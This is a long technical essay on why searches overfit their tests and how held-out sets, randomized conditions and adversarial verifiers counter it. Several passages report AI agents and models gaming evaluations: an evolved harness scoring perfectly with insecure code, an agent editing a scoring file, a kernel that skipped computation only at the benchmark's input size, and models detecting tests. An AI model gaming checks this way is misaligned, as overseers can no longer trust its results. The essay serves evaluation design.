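Small test sets are much more fragile. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. For that many candidates, the formula gives an error of up to 0.25, even if the entrants had chosen them all in advance. The actual error was probably smaller, because this bound covers the worst case and many entries resemble each other.

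The formula no longer holds once earlier scores influence later candidates. Blum and Hardt show this with a simple attack on a contest where entrants guess hidden yes/no labels:

1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each label, submit the majority vote of the sets that remain.

Each remaining set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 labels and 1,000 random sets, the final submission would match about 71% of the labels. On fresh data it would match 50%, because the attacker knows nothing about the subject. This 21-point error is three times the formula's limit for 1,000 candidates chosen in advance. In general, the attack's error grows with √(k/n), while the limit for candidates chosen in advance grows only with √((ln k)/n).

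Even without an attacker, an automated search can overfit to its tests, because it keeps whatever scored well and builds on it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes program search by language models as the code-writing version of this problem, and finds that leading models fit their programs to the tests even when nobody frames the task as an attack.

In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an AI agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent had data from six models and saw only its average prediction error on them. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent overfit to this evaluator in only 34 attempts, probably because the evaluator's score depended on just six models.

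### Revealing less with each answer

Revealing less about each result can make a held-out set last longer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for this called Thresholdout, which compares a candidate's average score on the open training data with its average on the hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the hidden-data average with random noise added.

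Most answers therefore reveal little. The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden cases, n, as long as the analyst's candidates overfit no more than roughly n² times.

Dwork and colleagues also give a counting argument that is easy to apply to a search. After b pass/fail answers, there are at most 2^b possible histories. For a given random seed, each history leads to one next candidate, so the search could have reached at most 2^b candidates at this point, and 2^b replaces k in the formula. With 1,000 hidden tests, the error can be about 0.07 after ten pass/fail answers and about 0.19 after a hundred. An exact score carries more information than a pass or fail, so the possible error grows faster when the search sees exact scores.

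Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the entrant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, the announced score can improve only about 20 times, so the number of possible sequences of announced scores stays fairly small even after thousands of submissions.

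The worst-case error is then of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √(ln k/n). The margin can be hard to choose in advance, so they offer a version that sets it automatically, counting an improvement only if it is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. When they tried the majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly inflated, but the Ladder showed only a small bias.

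The theorem's guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 1,000 tests and 1,000 submissions, the smallest error it can guarantee with 95% confidence is about 0.36, even with the best choice of margin, so the case for the Ladder at that size depends on experiments. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

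Entrants with several accounts are another problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that contests need something like the Ladder, but it estimates that the number of tests required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same should apply to parallel searches that share a hidden set and exchange information.

These methods also make the search harder. Someone fixing a program wants to know which test failed and why, but the Ladder is designed to withhold this. I would give detailed feedback on the visible tests and only pass/fail results on the hidden ones.

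### What happened on real leaderboards

People overfit leaderboards less than the theory allows. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, usually splits its test data into a public part, which produces the scores shown during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 3,600 public test cases and 8,400 private ones. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder would have produced almost the same ranking.

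*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites two 2019 studies that found progress on old benchmarks mostly carried over to new test data. One possible reason, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people who use the score only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

Some entrants tune their submissions to the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Its public results show a sharp peak that is absent from its private ones. But the eventual winner's lead was solid, so the public leader's fall did not mean that the final ranking was random.

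A fall in rank can also be due to chance. *MS MARCO* (2021) retested entries to a document-search leaderboard on private queries. With the same kind of relevance labels, the top public entry came third or fourth on average, depending on the metric. The private ranks were much less certain because they were based on only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) charts the contests with the largest differences between public and private scores over 15 years. Because these are the extremes, they show how large the differences can get but not how common large differences are.

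Automated searches can submit more often and are easier to push into overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, AI research agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximize their validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, this score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. A search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate applies much the same pressure as this extreme instruction.

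Careful data handling seems to help a great deal. *AIRA_2* (2026) fixes the data that guide its search, hides them from the agent and chooses the final submission on a separate set. On the test data, its choice after 24 hours was about 4 percentile ranks worse than the best solution it had found, and by 72 hours the gap was slightly smaller. The study attributes the remaining gap to noise rather than memorization. These results suggest that long searches don't have to overfit.

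### A perfect score in harness evolution

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from searches that improve agent harnesses. A harness is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools and control code. Each search rewrites the harness, tries the new versions on some tasks and keeps the better ones.

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for repairing insecure code. A repair succeeds if the program still works and a known attack on it fails. The original harness succeeded on 46.7% of the 30 tasks available to the search. In one variant, the search had access to the grader's raw error messages and accepted any new harness that did not lower the share of working programs. Its reported score was perfect, with every program working and every attack failing.

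Yu and colleagues read the code that the winning harness produced and found that it wasn't secure. The harness had not tampered with the grader, because the researchers had locked the scoring files and run each evaluation in isolation. They blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks that the search was optimizing for.

Other methods in the study failed less severely. The researchers held back 30 tasks with familiar types of crash and 30 with types that the search had never seen. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier method for evolving agents, raised security by 20 points on the visible tasks but did not improve it on either held-out set. Some of its harnesses treated every task as containing a particular memory error. Because the gain also disappeared on familiar crash types, a randomly drawn held-out set would have been enough to expose the failure.

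Harmony Harness, the team's own method, gained 36.6 points on the visible tasks, 26.6 on the familiar crash types and 20 on the new ones. Testing only on the familiar types would therefore have overstated its gain on new ones, although with 30 tasks in each set, the difference is only two tasks.

In *EVO-BENCH* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine language models each evolved a harness using 160 visible tasks. The researchers then froze each final harness and scored it once on 448 different tasks. The original harness scored 29.7 on these, and the best evolved one scored 46.3, so a large part of the improvement carried over to unseen tasks.

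The visible scores were still too high. For all nine models, the final held-out score was 0.3 to 7.8 points lower than the average of the best visible scores reached during the run. Selection probably explains some of this, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The models also found good designs early and then made harmful changes in later rounds. A designer could avoid some of that damage by saving earlier versions and using a separate set of tasks to choose among them.

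### Secrecy, single use and replacement

Test answers have to be kept out of reports as well as test files. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. In the first experiment, a report on failed cases also printed the expected answers, so an agent could memorize them. For the second, the researchers removed the answers from the report and fixed a random split, with 151 recordings for the search and 107 for the final test. They told the agents that a hidden set existed, without revealing its contents, and did the final scoring themselves.

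The search must also have no access to the grader. When Yu and colleagues deliberately removed their protections, the agent edited the scoring file, and the run's reported scores were 100% on every measure. Their normal setup cuts off the network, keeps the held-out tasks out of the agent's environment and restores the scoring files after every change.

Single use means that each set of tests has one purpose. The designer uses the visible tests to guide the search, a second set to choose among the finalists, and a third to estimate how good the winner is. If there are too few tests for three sets, the designer can still see how large the error might be by setting k in the formula to the number of finalists.

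Some reuse is hard to avoid, so it helps to set a limit before the search begins. Suppose a designer wants to allow 20 pass/fail answers and keep the error within 0.05, with 95% confidence. The counting argument gives k = 2^20, and the formula then requires about 3,500 tests. With only 1,000 tests, the designer would have to accept an error of about 0.09 or allow fewer answers.

Once the limit is reached, the designer can move the old hidden tests to the visible suite, where their detailed results will help the search, and then needs new hidden tests. Tests from the same pool will have the same blind spots, so it's worth writing some from the specification again. A single test needs replacing sooner if someone uses its failure to fix a candidate. The fixed candidate will probably pass that test, but a different test of the same requirement can show whether the repair works more generally.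 New tests may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the designer should run the previous winner on them before comparing it with a new candidate.

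## Randomizing the conditions of the test

A held-out test becomes less reliable as the search produces more candidates, because its content stays the same. The designer can instead draw new test conditions for every evaluation, a method roboticists call domain randomization. A controller that can walk on only one simulated floor then does badly whenever the test uses a different one. Roboticists also use the method in training, so that a controller learns under many conditions from the start.

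Random test conditions are easy to generate and hard to memorize. But the designer chooses the range they are drawn from, and drawing more of them will not reveal a flaw that appears only outside that range.

### Setting up the draws

The procedure has five steps.

1. List everything the evaluator holds fixed. For a simulated robot, this includes the friction of the floor, the mass of each part and the delay between a command and the movement. For a program, it includes the values and sizes of the inputs.
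2. Decide which of these a sound candidate may rely on, and leave them alone.
3. Choose a range for each of the others.
4. Draw fresh values for each evaluation, and run the candidate under several draws.
5. Combine the results into one score, using the mean, a low quantile or the worst case.

The first step is harder than it looks, because many fixed conditions are accidents of how someone wrote the evaluator. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, gives the example of a sensor that returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. A simulator has to return a specific number, and if that number is always 7, controllers can come to depend on it, even though the real reading is only guaranteed to fall within the range.

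The second step is to decide what the true target is. A robot may rely on a flat floor if it will work in a warehouse, but not if it will make deliveries. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) proposes writing such decisions down for programs that run on graphics chips, as explicit conditions on properties such as the size and range of the inputs. Otherwise, two engineers can disagree about whether a program that fails on an unusual input is wrong. Veit also recommends that every contract include a known bad program that passes basic tests, so that designers can confirm that their check rejects it.

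Fresh draws add luck to the scores, since one candidate may get easier conditions than another. The designer can reduce this by giving every candidate in a round the same draws and making new ones for the next round. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a test bed for humanoid robots, similarly pairs each randomized episode with an unrandomized one that has the same random seed, in order to measure the effect of randomization itself.

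Pairing can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose two controllers' scores each vary from floor to floor with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 14.1 points on separately drawn floors but 6.3 points on shared floors, so the designer needs a fifth as many draws for the same precision.

### How the scoring rule changes the winner

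Suppose three controllers get scores from 0 to 100 on random floors, with these invented results. The 5% quantile is the score that a controller reaches on at least 95% of floors.

| Controller | Results | Mean | 5% quantile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 on 90% of floors, 0 on the rest | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 85 on 98% of floors, 20 on the rest | 83.7 | 85 | 20 |
| C | 60 on every floor | 60 | 60 | 60 |

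The mean selects A, which fails on one floor in ten. This could be the right choice if the robot can get up and try again. The 5% quantile selects B, whose failures are too rare to affect it. The worst case selects C, which is mediocre everywhere but never falls below 60.

In practice, the designer sees only the worst of the conditions drawn. With 20 draws, there is a 67% chance that none of B's bad floors is drawn, in which case B beats C. With 200 draws, the chance is only 2%. Adding draws therefore makes the rule stricter as well as making the score more precise. A quantile doesn't become stricter with more draws, but it takes many draws to estimate. With 20 draws, the 5% quantile depends on one or two results.

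Worst-case scoring also gives the edges of the range a lot of influence. If one of the draws is a floor that no controller can walk on, every controller scores zero and the evaluator loses all its resolution. Worst-case scoring is usually right for testing a program's correctness, since a program should give the right answer on every valid input.

### How many draws a rare flaw needs

The chance of catching a flaw follows from the formula for random held-out tests. If the flaw appears in a share q of conditions, n independent draws reveal it at least once with probability

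1 − (1 − q)^n.

It takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that affects 5% of conditions, and about 3,000 to have the same chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, a flaw that affects a fraction q of conditions takes 3/q draws. If a candidate passes n draws without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 3/n of conditions.

A search makes this harder because it submits many candidates. If 1,000 candidates each have a flaw that appears in 0.1% of conditions, about 50 of them will pass 3,000 draws. Reducing the expected number of false passes to 0.05 takes about 9,900 draws per candidate.

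Drawing new test conditions each round helps if the search keeps retesting its leading candidates. A candidate that stays on top for 50 rounds of 20 draws has faced 1,000 conditions, which gives a 63% chance of revealing a flaw that appears in 0.1% of conditions. If the search stores the first score and never repeats the test, the chance is only 2%.

Drawing each condition independently can make dangerous combinations too rare in the test. Suppose a robot falls only when the ground is icy, the battery is weak and the joints are stiff, and each condition comes up in a tenth of the draws. All three come up together in one draw in a thousand, but a robot could easily meet all three at once on a cold day. The designer can draw related conditions together, or search for conditions under which the candidate fails.

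### From noisy simulators to walking robots

Jakobi wanted to evolve robot controllers in simulation because physical trials took so long. One earlier experiment took 65 hours to evolve a controller that steered a small wheeled robot around obstacles. A detailed simulator could also be slow, and expensive to build.

Jakobi divided a simulation into two parts. The "base set" contains the few interactions between robot and environment that the behaviour needs, and the designer models these with some care. The second part is everything else that must be given some value for the simulator to run. Jakobi varied this part at random from trial to trial and averaged each controller's score over several trials. A controller that relied on it would score unreliably and tend to lose to one that relied only on the base set. Successful controllers also had to tolerate small errors in the base set, because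 no model is exact.

He hypothesized that controllers that scored reliably in a simulation built this way would work in reality, no matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulation was. He tested this on two real robots. One was a small wheeled robot that performed a simple memory task. The other hung from a gantry, used a camera to tell a triangle from a square, and moved towards the triangle. In both cases, controllers that scored reliably in simulation were also very robust in reality.

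These tasks were simple enough for Jakobi to identify the base set by hand. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that he gave no general method for choosing what to vary or how. They argue that the technique therefore often takes many experiments and much fine-tuning, and that it is hard to know how to add noise for legged robots. They instead use a few physical trials to learn where the simulator can be trusted.

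Later projects randomized much more. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues varied the appearance of simulated scenes, including textures and lighting, to train vision systems for real cameras. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The training program automatically widened a randomization range once the hand did well at its edge, so nobody had to guess the final width in advance. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) lists other successes on real robots, such as swinging a peg into a hole and opening a drawer.

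Domain randomization is now standard for humanoid robots, according to *FADA* (2026). *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) varies friction, masses, motor settings and delays, and pushes the simulated robots as they walk. When the pushes came every one to three seconds, two newer training algorithms still learned quickly, but PPO, a widely used one, struggled. A hard enough range of conditions can therefore stop a search from finding good controllers even when they exist.

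Choosing what to vary still takes trial and error. In *HuMBLE* (2026), humanoid controllers that worked in simulation often stumbled in reality because their ankles were too stiff when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The simulated ground had been too smooth to reveal this. The team added random height differences at points 10 centimetres apart, but only from the midpoint of training, so the controllers could first learn the intended style of movement on flat ground.

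### Ranges that are too wide

A controller without information about how slippery the floor is has to move in a way that works on all the floors in its range, and a wider range requires more cautious movement. *FADA* notes that broad randomization often produces overly conservative controllers, and *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) likewise notes the loss of agility.

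*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured the effect by training a humanoid with three sets of ranges. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The intermediate ranges could be expected to do best, because the researchers had already tuned them to balance robustness against accuracy, but the experiment shows that a range can be too wide as well as too narrow.

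Measuring the real machine can keep the randomization range narrow. The 2025 study that raised concerns about agility estimated a robot's motor parameters from its movements. The real robot walked, while the simulated one gradually fell over with the default parameters but walked with the fitted ones. A test in the default simulator would have wrongly rejected the controller, and a wide range centred on the wrong values could still have penalized it on many draws.

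### Why the best average is too high

A search that tests candidates on a finite set of random simulators can overfit to that set, just as it can overfit to a set of hidden tests. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting error the simulation optimization bias.

Let J(θ) be the true average score of a controller θ over the whole range of conditions, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average over n sampled simulators. The bias is

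E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ),

where E is the average over all the samples that the designer might draw. It can never be negative. On any sample, the top score is at least as high as the score of the controller that is truly best. That controller's sampled score is correct on average, so the top score is on average at least as high as the true optimum.

In an invented example, half of all floors are slippery and half are rough. One controller scores 1 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, a second does the reverse, and a third scores 0.6 on both. The third has the best true average, 0.6. But if the search draws only one floor, one of the specialists always scores 1, so the bias is 0.4. The bias falls to 0.2 with two floors, 0.125 with four and about 0.05 with ten.

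Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows, on average, as the number of sampled simulators increases. They also estimate how far a controller falls short of the best possible one. The designer draws a sample of simulators, searches for the best controller on that sample and compares its score with the candidate's on the same simulators. On average, this overestimates the true shortfall, so it is a cautious test for deciding when to stop training. The extra search takes much more computation than rerunning the candidate.

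The team used this stopping rule to train controllers for two real devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Both controllers learned only in simulation and worked on the hardware. But the theory assumes that reality is one more draw from the range of simulated conditions, so a small estimated bias doesn't mean that the range is right.

As with held-out tests, rescoring the winner on fresh draws gives an unbiased score. In the example with one floor, the winning specialist scored 1, but it would average 0.5 on fresh floors.

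### Random inputs for GPU programs

KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark, shows how much a random test can miss. Each of its 250 problems gives a language model code written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The model has to write a faster kernel, a program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). The evaluator runs both versions on a few random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs agree within a tolerance.

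In the original benchmark, most of these inputs were numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and some tasks are insensitive to inputs in that range. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) gives the example of subtracting 2 from every number and then applying ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If every input is below 1, the answer is always zero, so a program that only returns zeros will pass.

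Their second example averages the output of softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The average of d such numbers is always 1/d, so a program that returns this constant is correct on every input, and the flaw is in the task.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. They sampled three generated programs for each of the 100 simplest problems and had a language model, o3-mini, look for flaws and write tests to expose them. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on all the programs that one AI system had written for these problems. They attribute the overstatement mainly to conditions that KernelBench never varied, such as the inputs' shapes and memory layout. One program that had passed KernelBench could read uninitialized memory if it used more parallel threads than there were numbers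 to process.

Not everyone would call all of these programs wrong. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps the shapes fixed, because much of a GPU program's speed can come from building it for one size. One program ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because its main loop always covered exactly 64 channels. It is correct for users whose data always has 64 channels but wrong for anyone with more. Another 2025 revision of the benchmark, robust-kbench, also tests other input shapes.

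KernelBench-Verified instead varies the input values. Each program has to pass on the original inputs and on hidden versions multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negated inputs caught the most failures, including a program by GPT-5.5 that was supposed to compute ReLU. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and all the original inputs were positive, so the program returned its input without computing anything, which gave it a measured speedup of 374 times.

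Under the new rules, GPT-5.5's average speedup across the benchmark fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times, so its programs were slower than PyTorch on average. But the researchers had also made PyTorch faster by turning on TF32, a mode that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent chips. The faster baseline explains most of the fall. On problems that chain several operations together, it alone reduced the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then reduced it to 0.85.

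The hidden inputs mattered more on single-operation problems, where cheating was easiest. They reduced the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then reduced it to 0.90. On a logarithmic scale, the hidden inputs account for about 38% of the fall in speedup on single operations but only 5% on chains. They exposed a wrong program from at least one of seven models on 35 of the benchmark's 250 problems.

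### Better inputs instead of more draws

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used mutation testing to find out which faults KernelBench's random inputs miss. They inserted faults and kept the 7,384 that they could expose with a valid input. The official check, which uses five random inputs per problem, missed 16.9% of these. It missed only 8.7% of simple arithmetic faults but 78.6% of faults in numerical precision.

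More draws from the same range would not have caught many of these faults. If all inputs are positive, removing a ReLU never changes the output, so q is zero and the detection formula gives zero for any n. Other faults went undetected because the tolerance was too loose. In one problem, the correct outputs average 0.0000025 and the check accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returns only zeros passes.

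Du and colleagues then found that KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more of the faults in their test set than the official check did. The new inputs contributed 4.0 points and a tighter tolerance contributed the other 4.5. Multiplying every input by a constant doesn't change its shape or structure, so many faults at the edges of arrays still went undetected.

Selecting inputs for the faults they reveal worked much better. The researchers used half of the faults to choose two inputs per problem, and these inputs caught 94.8% of the other half, compared with 82.9% for five random inputs. Ordinary random inputs were still useful, because 90 faults appeared only on them. The best sets usually combined one random input with one or two designed to expose a particular weakness.

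Wider ranges also caught more faults but produced false rejections. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published test method that draws numbers across six orders of magnitude, and it rejected correct programs 107 times. Two correct programs can add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different rounding errors. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, those errors can exceed the tolerance. Running each input through a reference solution first, as with any new test, will catch these cases.

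*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a large search at Amazon that ran a randomized robustness check, with new shapes and extreme values, on only 2.6% of candidates but on 94.9% of the programs that became the best so far. Of the best-so-far programs it checked, 95.9% passed. The team repeated the check with 16 random seeds before submitting a program to the public leaderboard. One leading program passed with every shape but overflowed its 16-bit format on extreme inputs. The team replaced it with a sound one, and the speedup on that problem fell from 1.62 to about 0.48 times.

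### Flaws that random conditions hide

Random values can hide a flaw by averaging it out. One KernelBench problem multiplies a large table of predictions by a list of targets and reduces the result to a single average. A program written by Kimi K2.6 matched the targets to the rows of the table instead of the columns. Because the predictions and targets were independent random numbers, the average came out almost the same, and the program passed all four versions of the inputs. Inputs with a pattern, such as predictions that grow from left to right, could expose the mistake.

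Zhang and colleagues found this program when they had two language models read the 453 programs that had passed the new tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged six, and a manual review judged four of these to be wrong. One model alone flagged eight more that used incorrect algebra but stayed within the tolerance. These four and eight make up 2.6% of the 453 programs, and the true share could be higher.

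Conditions outside the chosen range are a more basic problem. A million draws of mass and friction on smooth ground might not have revealed the stiff ankles of the stumbling humanoids in *HuMBLE*. The designer can get some warning by keeping one kind of condition, or the outer part of a range, out of the search and testing the winner on it. A failure there suggests that the candidate depends on the range used in the search, but the designer still has to think of the condition to test.

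Some candidates can detect the test. The ReLU program returned its input unchanged only if the input had the size that KernelBench uses, and ran a correct ReLU on any other size. An evaluator that varied only the size would have accepted it. To catch such a program, the evaluator has to keep KernelBench's size and change the values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also anticipate their four fixed multipliers. Drawing the multipliers at random would make this harder, as long as the range stays narrow enough for correct programs to pass.

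Another option is to hide the test conditions from the model. Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and had the models rewrite the four wrong programs, and none of the earlier exploits worked. But a model needs the dimensions to write a fast program legitimately. Language models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and randomizing the inputs won't prevent this if the tests still share some feature that real use lacks.

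## Searching for the test a flawed candidate fails

A flaw that appears in one condition out of 100,000 takes about 300,000 random draws to find with 95% confidence. Searching for a condition that exposes the flaw can be much quicker. An adversarial verifier is a program, model or person that does this search. It may look for an input that distinguishes two candidates, conditions where one candidate fails, or a flawed candidate that the evaluator accepts. The main hazard is that the new test may be wrong and reject sound candidates.

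### Inputs on which two candidates differ

If two programs agree on every test so far but aren't equivalent, their outputs differ on some other input. When each input has only one correct output, at least one of the programs is wrong on that input, and a trusted source can show which.

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) uses this idea to build short programs from a given set of operations. The method relies on a constraint solver, software that finds values meeting a list of logical conditions or shows that none exist. Samanta's lecture slides, *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, present the method as a loop.

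1. Find a program that matches every example so far. If there is none, stop, because the operations can't produce the right program.
2. Look for a second program that also matches every example, together with an input on which the two programs differ. This is called a distinguishing input.
3. If there is one, ask a trusted source, known as an oracle, for the correct output. Add the answer to the examples and return to step 1.
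4. If there is none, every remaining program behaves the same way. Check one of them with a separate verifier.

One of Samanta's examples is a program that marks the rightmost 0 in a binary number. For 00100000 the answer is 00000001, and for 00100101 it is 00000010. The program can use each of three operations once: add 1, flip every bit, and AND, which compares two numbers and keeps a 1 only where both have one.

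Suppose the loop starts with only the first example. Two kinds of program fit it:

- Program A flips the bits of x and ANDs the result with x + 1.
- Program B ANDs x with its own flipped bits, which always gives 0, and then adds 1.

Program B returns 1 for every input. That is correct for every even number, so more even examples would never expose its flaw. The solver proposes 00100101, for which A returns 00000010 and B returns 00000001. The oracle's answer eliminates B. No other program built from these operations fits both examples, so the loop ends with A.

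Random testing would have separated these two quickly, because they differ on half of all inputs. A solver is more useful when the difference is rare. If two programs differ on one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs, a million random tests have a 0.02% chance of finding it, whereas a solver can compute that input directly. But solvers work less well on large programs, and Jha and colleagues' method is for programs without loops.

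Each answer from the oracle eliminates at least one behaviour, so k possible behaviours need at most k − 1 questions. If every answer eliminates half of them, about log₂ k questions are enough. For 1,000 behaviours, that is about 10 questions instead of up to 999. An input that splits the remaining candidates evenly is therefore worth looking for when answers are hard to obtain.

The oracle is often another piece of software, but *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that it can be a human user. Jha and colleagues also used their method to simplify deliberately obscured code, such as malware. The obscured program can then be the oracle, since running it gives the output that the simpler version has to match.

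The loop can still end with a wrong program. If no combination of the available operations is correct, an incorrect one may happen to fit all the examples, so the last step needs a separate check.

Differential testing applies the same idea to programs too large for a solver. The tester runs both programs on many inputs and looks for disagreements. This finds differences without an oracle, but the tester still needs one to decide which program is wrong. The study of solved SWE-bench issues found that only 28.6% of the patches that behaved differently from the developers' own were certainly incorrect. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, because both programs may contain the same mistake.

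### Conditions that make a candidate fail

An adversarial verifier can also work on a single candidate if failure is easy to recognize, as when a robot falls over. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. The verifier could choose only the starting conditions: the shape of the car's track and the humanoid's initial pose.

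The method needs a model that predicts which starting conditions are dangerous. This is hard to train on the finished controller because it almost never fails. A typical humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 episodes, after about 300,000 episodes of training. Uesato and colleagues instead used records from earlier in training, when the controllers were worse and failed more often. The search then has three steps:

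1. Draw many starting conditions from the ordinary range.
2. Run the controller only on the one that the model rates most dangerous.
3. Repeat with new draws until the controller fails.

The table gives the median results for five controllers of each kind.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, adversarial search | 5 | 33 |
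| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, adversarial search, including training the model | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The saving in time is smaller than the saving in episodes because training the model takes most of the time. On a physical robot, where each episode is much slower, the saving in episodes would matter more.

The method assumes that weak controllers fail in much the same situations as strong ones. If the finished controller has a new kind of flaw, the model may steer the search away from it. The researchers also tried a simpler approach, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid, but for one of the five controllers it found no failures. That controller had learned to handle those conditions while still failing on others.

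### From failures to a failure rate

An adversarial search finds failures much more often than they would occur in real use, so the raw share of failed trials is far too high. The designer can correct for this by giving each trial a weight. If condition x has probability P(x) in ordinary use and Q(x) in the search, the estimated failure rate after n trials is

(1/n) × Σ c(x) × P(x)/Q(x),

where c(x) is 1 if the candidate failed and 0 if it didn't.

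For example, suppose 1% of floors are icy in real use, but the designer makes the floor icy in half of 200 trials. The robot falls in 20 of the 100 icy trials and in none of the others. Icy floors are 50 times as common in the test, so each fall counts as 1/50 of a fall, and the 20 falls count as 0.4. The estimated failure rate is 0.4/200, or 0.2%, while the raw rate is 10%.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the search has some chance of trying every condition that could cause a failure. Uesato and colleagues show that it is most precise when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) multiplied by the square root of the chance of failure at x. In their experiments, estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. But if the model rates some dangerous conditions as safe, the search will rarely try them and the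 estimate will usually be too low.

Adversarial testing can also break ties between candidates. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid controllers saved at different points in training. With random testing, 36 of them had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so the designer would have had to pick among them at random. Adversarial testing quickly exposed the weak ones, and the controller it selected was more than three times as reliable as one picked at random.

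### Near-collisions between aircraft

Some failures depend on a sequence of events instead of one starting condition. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) looked for such sequences in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

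The search chose what the pilots did when they were not following an instruction from ACAS X. It received a large reward for a near-collision. Otherwise it received a penalty proportional to the smallest distance between the aircraft, so it could make progress before it found a failure. It also received more reward for likely events than for unlikely ones. Because the simulator was complicated, the search chose the seeds for its random number generators instead of controlling each variable directly, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains.

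The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcome, so the 18% is not an estimate of the risk in flight. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000.

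Many of the failures were little use to the designers. In some, a pilot first flew the opposite way to the instruction, or suddenly climbed towards another aircraft as it passed. Lee and colleagues thought these cases were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots get. In one encounter with three aircraft, it was unclear whether any instruction could have prevented the near-collision.

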